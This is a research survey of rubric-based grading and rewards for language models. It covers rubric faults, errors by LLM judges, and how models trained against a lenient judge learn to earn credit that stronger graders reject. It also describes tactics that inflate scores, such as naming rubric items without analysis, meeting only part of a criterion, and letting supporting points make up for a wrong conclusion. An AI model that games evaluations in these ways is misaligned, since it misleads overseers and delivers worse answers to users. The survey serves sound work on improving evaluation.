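Mahmoud and colleagues describe an underlying asymmetry: a rubric author can list the facts, warnings and formats that a good reply should contain, but nobody can list every way a reply can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false. This matters less for the facts on the list, because a correctness criterion that states the right value gives no credit for a wrong one. It matters most for the rest of the reply, where false claims usually lose no points. Since each additional true claim on the list earns points, a writer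 who is unsure has good reason to say more.

### How much of the weight rests on presence

To measure the imbalance, Mahmoud and colleagues took 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, and classified them by what the judge has to check. They classified HealthBench's criteria the same way. The figures below are percentages of total points.

| Category | Typical criterion | Their main rubrics | HealthBench |
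|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Listing of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Specific assertion | States a particular fact | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a health professional | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| Style and communication | Uses language a layperson understands | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2** | **76.1** |
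| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| **All absence-based** | | **8.6** | **22.5** |

Criteria for including something carry 90.2 per cent of the weight, those for avoiding something or being free of error carry 8.6 per cent, and the small remainder fits no category. HealthBench puts nearly three times as much weight on avoiding something or being free of error. Its physicians wrote many penalties for specific bad advice, whereas the rubrics in the training data contain no negative weights.

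More than half of the 90.2 per cent consists of specific assertions, which are correctness criteria under the narrower definition given earlier. Reclassifying them lowers the presence share to about 41 per cent in the main rubrics and 45 per cent in HealthBench, so HealthBench no longer appears to have an advantage. Bare mentions of a topic, the crudest kind of presence criterion, account for under 5 per cent in both.

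These adjusted shares are rough because a language model did the classifying, and some of its choices look doubtful. One HealthBench example of a specific assertion is a criterion that the reply "advises reasons for seeking healthcare advice", which does not specify any particular fact. Another example, classified as listing of items, requires the reply to explain that the features of two kinds of skin condition overlap, which is an assertion. A human count under a stricter definition could be several points higher or lower. It would probably not change the finding that rubrics give little weight to errors, because the two absence-based categories are the easiest to recognise.

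Mahmoud and colleagues propose the imbalance as one explanation for what happened when they trained a model on these rubrics, but they stress that their evidence is correlational.

### A taxonomy of faulty rubrics

A rubric is usually evaluated by the results of using it, which mixes up faults in the rubric with faults in the judge. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the faults of rubrics themselves. The study examined 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three generated by models, in four rounds. In the first round, three experts wrote free-form criticisms of each rubric, and GPT-5.2 used these to propose an initial list of faults. In each round the experts then labelled rubrics independently, noted what the list missed, and revised it together. They stopped when no new faults appeared, after 255 annotations.

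The result was eight failure modes. The last two columns show the percentage of human-written and generated rubrics with each fault.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a factual check without an answer or a procedure | 42.1 | 46.7 |
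| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong goal, or demands more than the prompt does | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| Missing criteria | Has nothing to cover an expected requirement | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Hackable | Allows a top score without better quality | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Redundant | Rewards the same thing twice | 26.3 | 23.3 |

A rubric is "hackable" if a writer could easily reach a top score by inflating something countable, such as length, headings, citations or repeated keywords, without making the answer more correct or more relevant. Qi and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a recommendation request that explicitly rewards stuffing, with 5 points for listing at least ten advantages and 5 for at least ten disadvantages.

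Only generated rubrics had this fault, but the numbers are small. The percentages could have come from as few as 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, in which case 13.3 per cent would be four rubrics. The experts agreed on the label in 93 per cent of pairwise comparisons. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to detect the eight faults, it did well on subjective wording but scored zero on hackable rubrics, so an automatic check of this kind can miss the fault most relevant here.

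The taxonomy's advice for fixing subjective wording can also make a rubric easier to hack if the author doesn't add safeguards. It suggests concrete checklists, numerical thresholds, examples or explicit decision rules. One sample rubric, for a professional email declining a meeting, gives points for a greeting, a sign-off and a proposed alternative time. A grader can check these quickly, but an awkward or rude email could include all of them. The sample also gives a point for containing no insults, which is one such safeguard.

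*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) applied the eight modes to three medical benchmarks. The main test case was HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. GPT-5.4, acting as the detector, labelled 65.4 per cent of criteria misaligned or rigid, 40.7 per cent subjective and 29.6 per cent non-atomic. It found a missing criterion in 97.7 per cent of conversations.

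Those percentages should be read with caution because other detectors gave very different ones. Across five models, the share of rubrics judged hackable ran from 1.6 to 41.9 per cent. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), averaged only 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault. The same models agreed far better, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether a reply met a given criterion. Checking a reply against a criterion is evidently a much better defined task than deciding whether the criterion is worth having, and agreement on the first is little evidence about the second. Omission was the fault that most detectors did find. In 89.1 per cent of conversations, a majority of the five judged that the rubric lacked a criterion for something the prompt required.

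Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether one of the faults changes scores. Many HealthBench Professional criteria require "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". The researchers split each of these into parts worth equal points and had the same judge regrade the same replies. Suppose a 6-point criterion requires at least one of three warnings and a reply gives one. The reply earns 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion requires all three, the reply earns 0 before and 2 after.

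The scores moved as expected from this arithmetic. In conversations with an affected criterion, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by 19. When both kinds were split and the same judge was used, six models lost 0.6 to 2.9 points over the whole benchmark and kept their ranking. On LiveMedBench, scores changed by less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, scores mostly rose because more than half of its "at least one" criteria are penalties.

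The experiment shows that the form of a criterion affects the total score, but not which form is right. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what a physician meant, since a patient may need only one suitable treatment. Splitting a criterion also doesn't change what it checks, so three criteria that each check whether a warning is mentioned are no better at detecting a wrong warning than the original criterion. Dixit and Hosseini did not test whether the other seven faults change scores.

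### What models leave out when they write the rubric

Writing rubrics by hand takes expert time, so many projects have a language model do it. *PanCanBench* gave GPT-5 the same instructions and sample replies as its specialists and scored 22 models with both sets of rubrics. Scores were 17.9 points higher on average with the generated rubrics, and the best model reached 95.2 per cent. In the ranking, 18 of the 22 models moved by one place or less. Generated criteria may therefore be good enough to rank models of very different ability, but they make all of them look closer to perfect.

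*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It has 1,147 pairs of replies, and the judge has to pick the one that people preferred. The researchers favoured pairs in which the worse reply looked better, for example because it was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of several judges got right with no rubric, with its own rubric and with the human one.

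| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The gap between the last two columns is 22 to 28 points, and is no smaller for GPT-5.1 than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. More computation did not close it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. Adding human criteria helped, raising Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4 per cent with two criteria to 85.3 per cent with eight.

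Across five generation methods, the models' rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 per cent of the models' criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too strong, since a criterion can be sensible even if no annotator thought of it.

In two of their cases, the generated rubric left out the judgement on which a good answer depended. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to notice the gap and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the calculation, so it favoured a reply that assumed 3 per cent over one that asked. Another user wanted Java code to translate every possible SQL database query into the language of a different database. People preferred the reply that called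 this infeasible and offered a limited version. The generated rubric treated the task as possible and rewarded particular libraries and design patterns. In both cases, the model had turned the request into a list of parts that an answer ought to have.

Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which appearance and quality conflict, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Each of their human criteria checked one thing and had a yes-or-no answer, and a senior reviewer kept only those with consensus. Such criteria worked well when a person had first worked out what the task required, so the format alone does not make a rubric shallow.

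### Where checkable criteria hold up

*RubricBench* is also good evidence for checkable criteria. With the human rubrics, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, chose correctly in 73.4 per cent of pairs, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro managed 57.3 per cent without a rubric. When a benchmark has to grade tens of thousands of replies, having experts write the rubric and a cheap model apply it saves a great deal of money.

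The second advantage is reproducibility. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a set of criteria that must allow independent and repeatable checks. If a laboratory publishes its criteria, others can repeat the grading later with a different judge, which they can't do with one expert's overall impression.

The third is that outsiders can inspect each criterion and argue with it, whereas a single grade out of ten has no separate parts to examine. Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert mark each finished criterion as valid or not, and the experts agreed on 93.9 per cent. Dixit and Hosseini could rewrite individual criteria and measure the effect only because they could read the physicians' requirements and the points attached to them.

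These advantages are greatest when the author can write the right answer into the criterion, such as a laboratory value, a contraindicated drug or a legal deadline. They also hold when the form is part of the task, as when a program needs its input in valid JSON, a standard data format. They are weakest when quality depends on whether the reasons support the conclusion, which of several risks matters most, or whether the response avoids errors that nobody listed. Authors who know this can still write criteria that are quick to check and hard to meet with padding. The prompt for generating rubrics in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) already includes both requirements, but a model may not follow them.

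## How an AI judge credits claims the answer did not make

A criterion that states the right answer only works if the judge checks for that answer. Suppose a rubric requires the reply to tell a patient with an eGFR of 25 to stop taking metformin. If the judge returns "met" because "metformin" and "eGFR" appear in the same paragraph, it has checked only that the terms are present, however carefully the author worded the criterion.

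### What the judge receives and returns

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the judge receives one message containing the prompt, the reply and the whole rubric. For each criterion it returns a short explanation followed by "true" or "false", and only the true-or-false value affects the score. The judge does not have to quote the reply, and no program checks the explanation against the reply. If the explanation wrongly states that the reply advises stopping a drug, the points still count. The judge made the errors described below even though it was instructed that a reply must satisfy every part of a criterion.

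Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how often such verdicts are right. They collected 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion, had people decide whether the output met the criterion, and gave the same pairs to 18 models. Some outputs were research reports and others transcripts of a model working on a programming task. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so random guessing scores 50. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, about the same as the human annotators scored against the final labels. The best judge of coding transcripts, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4.

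A judge's overall accuracy usually overstates how well it checks reasoning. On research reports, 16 of the 18 judges were better at checking format than logic. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 93.9 and 84.6.

Judges also risk becoming less accurate when they grade a long output on several criteria at once. Peng and colleagues had judges grade coding transcripts, which averaged 49,000 tokens (word fragments), on four or five criteria per call. Every judge tested this way became less accurate, often by ten points or more. With research reports, which averaged 7,000 tokens, accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. Mahmoud and colleagues, who used even shorter replies, found that grading each medical criterion separately changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

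### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on verdicts like these. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, using each of two judges for both medicine and science. The medical runs used 12,519 training prompts and the science runs used 19,806, all with rubrics from RubricHub. Other training settings were identical.

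The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of three of the most capable models then available, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same replies with the same rubrics and instructions. Only the judge differed, so any gap between a judge's score and the panel's came from the judging and not from the rubric. The panel's verdicts were not used in training.

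To choose the judges, the researchers compared several candidates with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per subject. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the panel | 82.9 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Credits what the panel rejects | 10.3 | 19.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
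| Rejects what the panel credits | 6.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Both judges wrongly credited criteria more often than they wrongly rejected them. Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was far more lenient, wrongly crediting 37.1 per cent of medical criteria and wrongly rejecting only 1.0 per cent. False credit mostly inflates scores in a benchmark, but it does more damage in training, because the model learns to write more replies like those that earned it.

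### The exploitation rate

The researchers measured this with an exploitation rate. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 25 training steps and had each copy answer the same 300 test prompts per subject. Let $w_{ij}$ again be the points of criterion $j$ for prompt $i$. Let $N_{ij}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the training judge credits that criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the checkpoint before, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{ij}^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion at checkpoint $t$, and 0 otherwise. The rate is

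$$\text{ExploitationRate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, N_{ij}^{(t)} J_{ij}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, N_{ij}^{(t)}}$$

The rate is the share of newly earned points that every model on the panel would reject. Suppose a model gains credit for three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three panel models reject the 5-point criterion, two reject the 3-point criterion, and none rejects the 2-point criterion. The 3-point criterion does not count towards the rate because one panel model accepts it, so the rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

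With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. The size of the trained model made little difference. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with the weak judge, also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

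A criterion that replies plainly meet usually gets credit at both checkpoints and so drops out of the calculation, while a borderline verdict can change from one reply to the next. Judging errors are therefore overrepresented among new credits from the beginning, so the starting values don't measure what the model had learned to exploit. The increase is better evidence of that, though part of it may have come from real improvements becoming rarer as training went on. Either way, the panel would have refused most of the new points that the weak judge gave late in training.

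The panel can also be wrong, since it too consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel's unanimous verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 in medicine and 0.803 in science. The strong judge scored almost the same, at 0.802 and 0.801, while the weak judge scored 0.763 and 0.745. These figures give little reason to believe the panel over the strong judge when the two disagree, so the 15 to 28 per cent is best read as a share of disputed credits. The case against the weak judge is stronger because experts agreed with it noticeably less than with the panel.

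The researchers call their rates of false credit lower bounds because they count a credit as false only when every panel model rejects it. The rates are lower bounds only if those unanimous rejections are correct. The measure also misses any false credit that both the training judge and a panel model grant. The comparison with experts doesn't settle how common either problem is, because it used different rubrics and replies from GPT-4 models, and a model trained to satisfy a judge may write replies that are harder to grade.

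### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, the training judge gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel refused. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the graders' explanations, then wrote a sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce. Mahmoud and colleagues clustered these sentences into three groups with two subtypes each, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned every case to a subtype.

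In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge accepted a reply that met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6 per cent, it treated something implied or missing as if the reply had stated it. In the remaining 29.4 per cent, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the precise claim. GPT-5.4's sentences deliberately leave out the subject matter, so the examples below are invented and use the patient on metformin again.

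| What the judge accepted | Share of cases (%) | Criterion | Reply that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several required parts | 32.9 | Tells the patient to stop metformin and to ask the prescriber for a replacement | "Stop taking metformin." |
| Too few items | 3.1 | Lists at least three symptoms of acid build-up | "Watch for muscle pain and trouble breathing." |
| A claim it inferred | 17.9 | States that metformin is unsafe below an eGFR of 30 | "At 25, your kidneys clear drugs slowly." |
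| A claim without its required support | 16.6 | Tells the patient to stop metformin because an eGFR of 25 is below the limit of 30 | "You should stop metformin." |
| A different but related idea | 8.3 | Tells the patient to stop metformin | "Ask your doctor about a lower dose." |
| The general topic | 21.1 | States that metformin is unsafe below an eGFR of 30 | "An eGFR of 25 means your kidneys can handle metformin." |

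Most of these replies are incomplete rather than wrong. The last one is dangerous, and a judge that only matches topics would give it the same credit as a correct reply. The classification groups replies that left out the required claim with replies that contradicted it, so the 21.1 per cent doesn't measure the share of dangerous answers.

The largest subtype, in which the judge accepts half of a criterion, is an argument for atomic criteria, which have only one part. Combining a conclusion and its reason in one criterion preserves the link between them, but it relies on the judge to require the reason, which the judge failed to do in one case out of six.

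GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three groups were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed between subjects or during training. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect a basic limitation of judging by rubric. A rubric's author can therefore prepare for these mistakes without knowing which model will grade the answers, for example by adding that a general remark about kidney function does not count. The finding is less firm because people did not check the labels. The same two models sorted every case into the same short list, which could make the judges look more alike than they are.

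Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, but when they inspected the errors of leading models by hand, they too found judges that accepted partial evidence. They also found the opposite error, where a judge demanded particular wording or reasoning that the criterion did not require. Mahmoud and colleagues' classification could not include such cases because it covered only false credits.

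The three leading judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, also made most of their mistakes on different items. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent for research reports and 20.6 per cent for coding transcripts. Judges may therefore make the same kinds of error on different items, so a second judge from another company should catch many of the first one's mistakes. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helps less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

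### Reversing the criterion and the reply

Another way to test a judge is to reverse the meaning of what it reads and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with HealthBench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had first trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 per cent, depending on which model had written the replies. This might only reflect that some criteria are hard to meet, since even a perfect judge would reject most replies on those criteria. The reversals were meant to rule out that explanation.

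The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Mistral-7B, also a small model, rewrote one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations so that it meant the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge then graded each reply against both versions of the criterion. Its verdict changed as expected for only 16.8 per cent of replies by Google's Gemma model and 32.2 per cent of replies by Meta's Llama.

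Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, so they gave no false credit. This happened for 82.4 per cent of the Gemma replies and 64.7 per cent of the Llama replies, while the judge returned "met" both times for only 0.8 and 3.1 per cent. Two "not met" verdicts can both be right, because a reply that never mentions antibiotics fails both the criterion "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and its opposite. The test therefore can't show how often the judge ignored the change, and it gives almost no evidence that the judge is too generous.

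In a more informative companion test, Mistral-7B wrote two replies for each of 500 conversations, one designed to meet a criterion and one designed to violate it. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the tests in which researchers damage whole answers. The judge's verdicts on the 493 usable pairs were as follows.

| Reply written to meet the criterion | Reply written to violate it | Share of pairs (%) |
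|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | 37.7 |
| Met | Met | 21.7 |
| Not met | Not met | 22.7 |
| Not met | Met | 17.8 |

The judge returned "met" for 59.4 per cent of the replies that should have met the criterion and 39.5 per cent of those that should not, so it could tell them apart, but only poorly. Some of the wrong verdicts may come from HealthBench's negative criteria, which a small model could easily confuse because "met" there means that the reply has a fault. A model of this size is also much weaker than the judges that large benchmarks use, so the figures shouldn't be applied to GPT-4.1 or its successors. They are a reason for caution in projects that use a small model as the judge to save money.

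### Stricter instructions and quoted evidence

Telling the judge to be strict can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the model and the task. Peng and colleagues tested a prompt that required every criterion to be met explicitly and completely, using six models and a fifth of their data. On coding transcripts, the change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 11.8. GPT-OSS-120B gained 8.5 points there but lost 2.6 on research reports, where four of the six models did worse. A stricter judge gives fewer false credits but also refuses more valid ones.

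A more specific requirement is that the judge point to the words that earned the credit. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built this into RULERS, a scoring system described in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. RULERS first converts a rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for the whole task, and then divides the text into sentences or paragraphs. For each checklist item, the judge decides whether the feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites its evidence. Where possible, a program checks the citation against the text. Finally, the system adjusts the scores to match human ones, using 200 human-marked examples.

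To estimate how much the evidence step contributes, the researchers removed it and kept the rest, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The figures are quadratic weighted kappas, which measure agreement with human scores, correcting for chance and giving more weight to large disagreements.

| Task | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative student essays | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.374 |
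| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Without evidence, agreement fell on all four tasks, but by only 0.02 to 0.05, and the standard errors in that condition were 0.02 to 0.04. Removing the fixed checklist or the final adjustment lowered agreement more on every task. The experiment measured agreement on total scores, so it doesn't show how many false credits the citations prevented. None of the tasks required the expert knowledge that a medical or legal answer does. Hong and colleagues add that the method can't repair a vague rubric.

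Requiring the judge to quote the reply should help most when the judge has inferred a claim, because no sentence in the reply states it. It should help less when the judge accepts a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. For example, the judge could quote "An eGFR of 25 means your kidneys can handle metformin" as evidence that the reply discusses the safe limit. The program would confirm that the reply contains those words, but the judge would still decide whether they support the criterion. A criterion with several parts would need a separate quotation for each part, and there may be nothing to quote for a criterion that forbids something, such as inventing a fact.

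A judge may also invent a quotation for a claim that the answer does make. *SoK* (2026) proposes a design for grading legal examinations in which a program checks the judge's quotations and adds up the points. If a quotation fails the check, the system records the failure as its own error and never deducts points from the candidate for it.

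## How an answer can meet most criteria and reach the wrong conclusion

A better judge solves only part of the problem. A reply with a dangerous conclusion can outscore one with a safe conclusion because of how a rubric adds up points, even if every criterion is accurate and the judge applies each one correctly.

### A wrong decision that scores 82 per cent

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for an hour and asks what to do, and a rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once. It gives 5 points for each of nine supporting criteria, such as correctly stating the likely causes, the tests a hospital would run, and the medicines he should tell the doctors about. A reply that meets all nine but advises him to see his family doctor next week scores 45. A reply that tells him to call an ambulance and meets three of the nine scores 25.

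| | Wrong decision, nine others | Right decision, three others |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency decision (10 points) | 0 | 10 |
| Supporting criteria (45 points) | 45 | 15 |
| Rubric score | 45/55, or 82% | 25/55, or 45% |

In the first reply, points from other criteria make up for the missed decision, which is called compensation. Adding a criterion worth −10 for wrongly telling him to wait would lower the score only to 35/55, or 64 per cent, and HealthBench allows no larger weights.

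Let $W$ be the points for the emergency decision, with no penalty. The first reply earns 45 points and the second earns $W + 15$, so their order reverses only when $W$ is above 30. At exactly 30, both score 60 per cent. More generally, if there are $n$ supporting criteria worth $v$ points each and the safe reply meets $k$ of them, it comes out ahead of a wrong reply that meets them all only when

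$$W > (n-k)\,v$$

Raising the decision's weight only partly fixes the problem. The weight needed grows with every supporting criterion the author adds, and the wrong reply keeps its 45 points whatever the decision is worth. At $W = 31$ the wrong reply loses, but it still scores 59 per cent. Its score would fall below 20 per cent only if the decision were worth more than 180 points, and the total would then depend on little else.

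Rubrics in use often don't come close to such weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which describes a way of training models on rubric scores, includes a prompt for a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a question. The prompt defines a criterion as "Essential", with a weight of 5, if a response that misses it is invalid. "Important" criteria get 3 or 4 points and "Optional" ones 1 or 2. With one essential criterion, six important ones worth 4 and three optional ones worth 2, a response that misses only the essential criterion would be invalid by the prompt's definition but could still score 30/35, or 86 per cent.

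### Why the easy points come first

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which proposes a different way of combining criteria called ProRubric, attributes the problem to adding up the points. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model's reply meets criterion $i$, which carries $w_i$ points. The expected score before clipping is the usual weighted sum with $p_i$ in place of each verdict. Raising $p_i by a given amount therefore adds a fixed amount to the expected score, in proportion to $w_i$, regardless of how hard the criterion is to meet or how good the rest of the reply is. In the chest pain rubric, a model that improves its chance of the right decision from 50 to 60 per cent gains 1 point on average. If it goes from mentioning hospital tests in a fifth of its replies to mentioning them in all, it gains 4. Anything that maximises the total therefore has reason to target easy criteria,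 since the first improvement takes clinical reasoning that the model may not have, while the second takes a sentence it can already write.

The paper presents this as an argument about what the score rewards and does not prove that training will produce this result. Adding up the criteria never gives a model a higher score for getting the decision wrong, since a reply that meets all nine supporting criteria and also sends the man to hospital scores 100 per cent. The argument is therefore limited to cases where the model can't meet the hard criterion, or where effort spent on easy criteria leaves less for the hard one.

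The researchers tried to fix this by tripling the weight of the critical criteria (about one in seven) and removing the points for formatting and duplicates. A model trained on the new total score did no better on separate criteria written by physicians than one trained on the old total.

### Editing answers to see what earns points

If the argument is right, additions that take little effort should raise an answer's score, and removing the main advice should hardly lower it. Testing this requires no training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and recorded how the rubric score changed on a 100-point scale.

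| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

The paraphrase changed the score by about a point without changing the substance, so differences of that size mean little. By that standard, deleting the key recommendation barely lowered the score, and neither did recommending a needless test, which no criterion forbade. If the two effects simply add, an answer that lost its main advice and gained one unexplained term would score about 6 points higher than the original.

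Answers earned nothing for naming the topic but a good deal for naming a particular drug, test or condition, so listing specifics is an easy way to gain points. This is consistent with the small weight that medical rubrics give to merely mentioning a topic.

The 0.9-point loss is weaker evidence for compensation than the arithmetic is. A long answer may repeat its main advice elsewhere, so deleting one sentence may not remove it. The judge may also have inferred the missing advice from the rest of the answer, which Mahmoud and colleagues found to be a common error. The loss could therefore be small partly because of the judging rather than the weights.

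The researchers repeated part of the test in other fields, again with 300 prompts each. Naming an item raised the score by 2.4 points in general dialogue and by 1.3 in writing, though they could not distinguish the writing gain from zero. In science it lowered the score by 0.8. The science rubrics ask for work such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and 195 of the 300 insertions there did not change the score. Demanding criteria therefore make points harder to earn, but points earned by doing the work can still offset a wrong result.

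Compensation can also hide a right decision that comes too late. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows a reply to a real medical question from a model trained on a summed rubric. The reply first advises calling 911 after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. Even a perfect judge would have to mark it as meeting a criterion that requires only that the advice appear. The haemophilia rubric was stricter and required the call for help in the first one or two sentences, but a reply that fails that criterion can still make up the points further down.

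### How often the score and the conclusion part

Few benchmarks record an answer's share of points separately from whether its result is correct, but *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does. It tests 13 models on 413 research questions about US law and lets them search the web and a database of court decisions. Practising lawyers wrote the rubrics, which average 9.4 criteria worth 1, 2 or 3 points. At least one 3-point criterion in each rubric states the central legal conclusion. An answer counts as fully correct only if it meets every criterion and all its cited sources check out.

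| Model | Share of points (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.9 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0 | 12.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within 5 points of Claude Opus 4.8 on the first measure, but it gives only slightly more than half as many fully correct answers. The published averages imply that answers missing at least one criterion still earned roughly 70 per cent of the points.

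The gap between the columns exaggerates how often the conclusion was wrong, because an answer fails if it misses a single detail. On questions with 13 or more criteria, 15.2 per cent of answers were fully correct, against 41.8 per cent on those with six or fewer. The share of answers that missed a 3-point criterion, 29.5 per cent, is a better guide, but it is still approximate because a rubric may have several such criteria and the missed one need not be the conclusion. Judging errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The AI judge agreed with the lawyers' majority on whether an answer met every criterion in 86.7 per cent of cases, close to the 87.9 per cent for individual lawyers.

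*KWBench*, which covers business and other professional work, separates five core criteria, which test whether a reply identifies the kind of problem involved, from ten that reward depth and polish. One task involves an offer to buy a company, with a 48-hour deadline and a ban on talking to other buyers. A weak reply gives a competent valuation but misses that a buyer in such a hurry probably thinks the price is low. Claude Opus 4.6 missed at least one core criterion on 158 of 219 tasks, but on those tasks it still met about 60 per cent of the criteria for depth and polish. GPT-5.4 met 55 per cent on the tasks where it missed at least one core criterion.

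The benchmark gives such replies zero. If it added up the points instead, with 40 per cent of the weight on the core, a reply that missed one core criterion and met half of the others would score 62 per cent. These results come from a single author at a company, who used one AI judge. The judge was told to accept imperfect treatment of a point, which may inflate the 60 per cent. One core criterion per task checks only whether the model read the documents, so a reply that misses the core hasn't always solved the wrong problem.

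Correct answers are easier to separate from good steps in physics, because each problem has a definite answer. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 11,586 olympiad problems. Three AI judges split every solution into its steps and graded each step as correct, partly correct or wrong. Grok-4.2 got 33.7 per cent of the answers right and scored 47.6 for its steps. Claude Opus 4.6 got fewer answers right, 28.1 per cent, but had a higher step score, 49.6.

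Fifteen prize-winning school students got 48.5 per cent of the answers right and averaged 65.2 out of 100 for their steps. Even if every solution with a right answer earned full marks for its steps, the solutions with wrong answers must have averaged at least 32. The same calculation gives at least 30 for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 21 for Grok-4.2.

*PACE* (2026), a research mathematics benchmark, divides each checkpoint in a proof into three equally weighted claims, two supporting and one central. An attempt can therefore earn two thirds of a checkpoint's weight without establishing the central claim. The benchmark also reports whether the submission is a complete proof, separately from the points.

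### When a wrong conclusion deserves points

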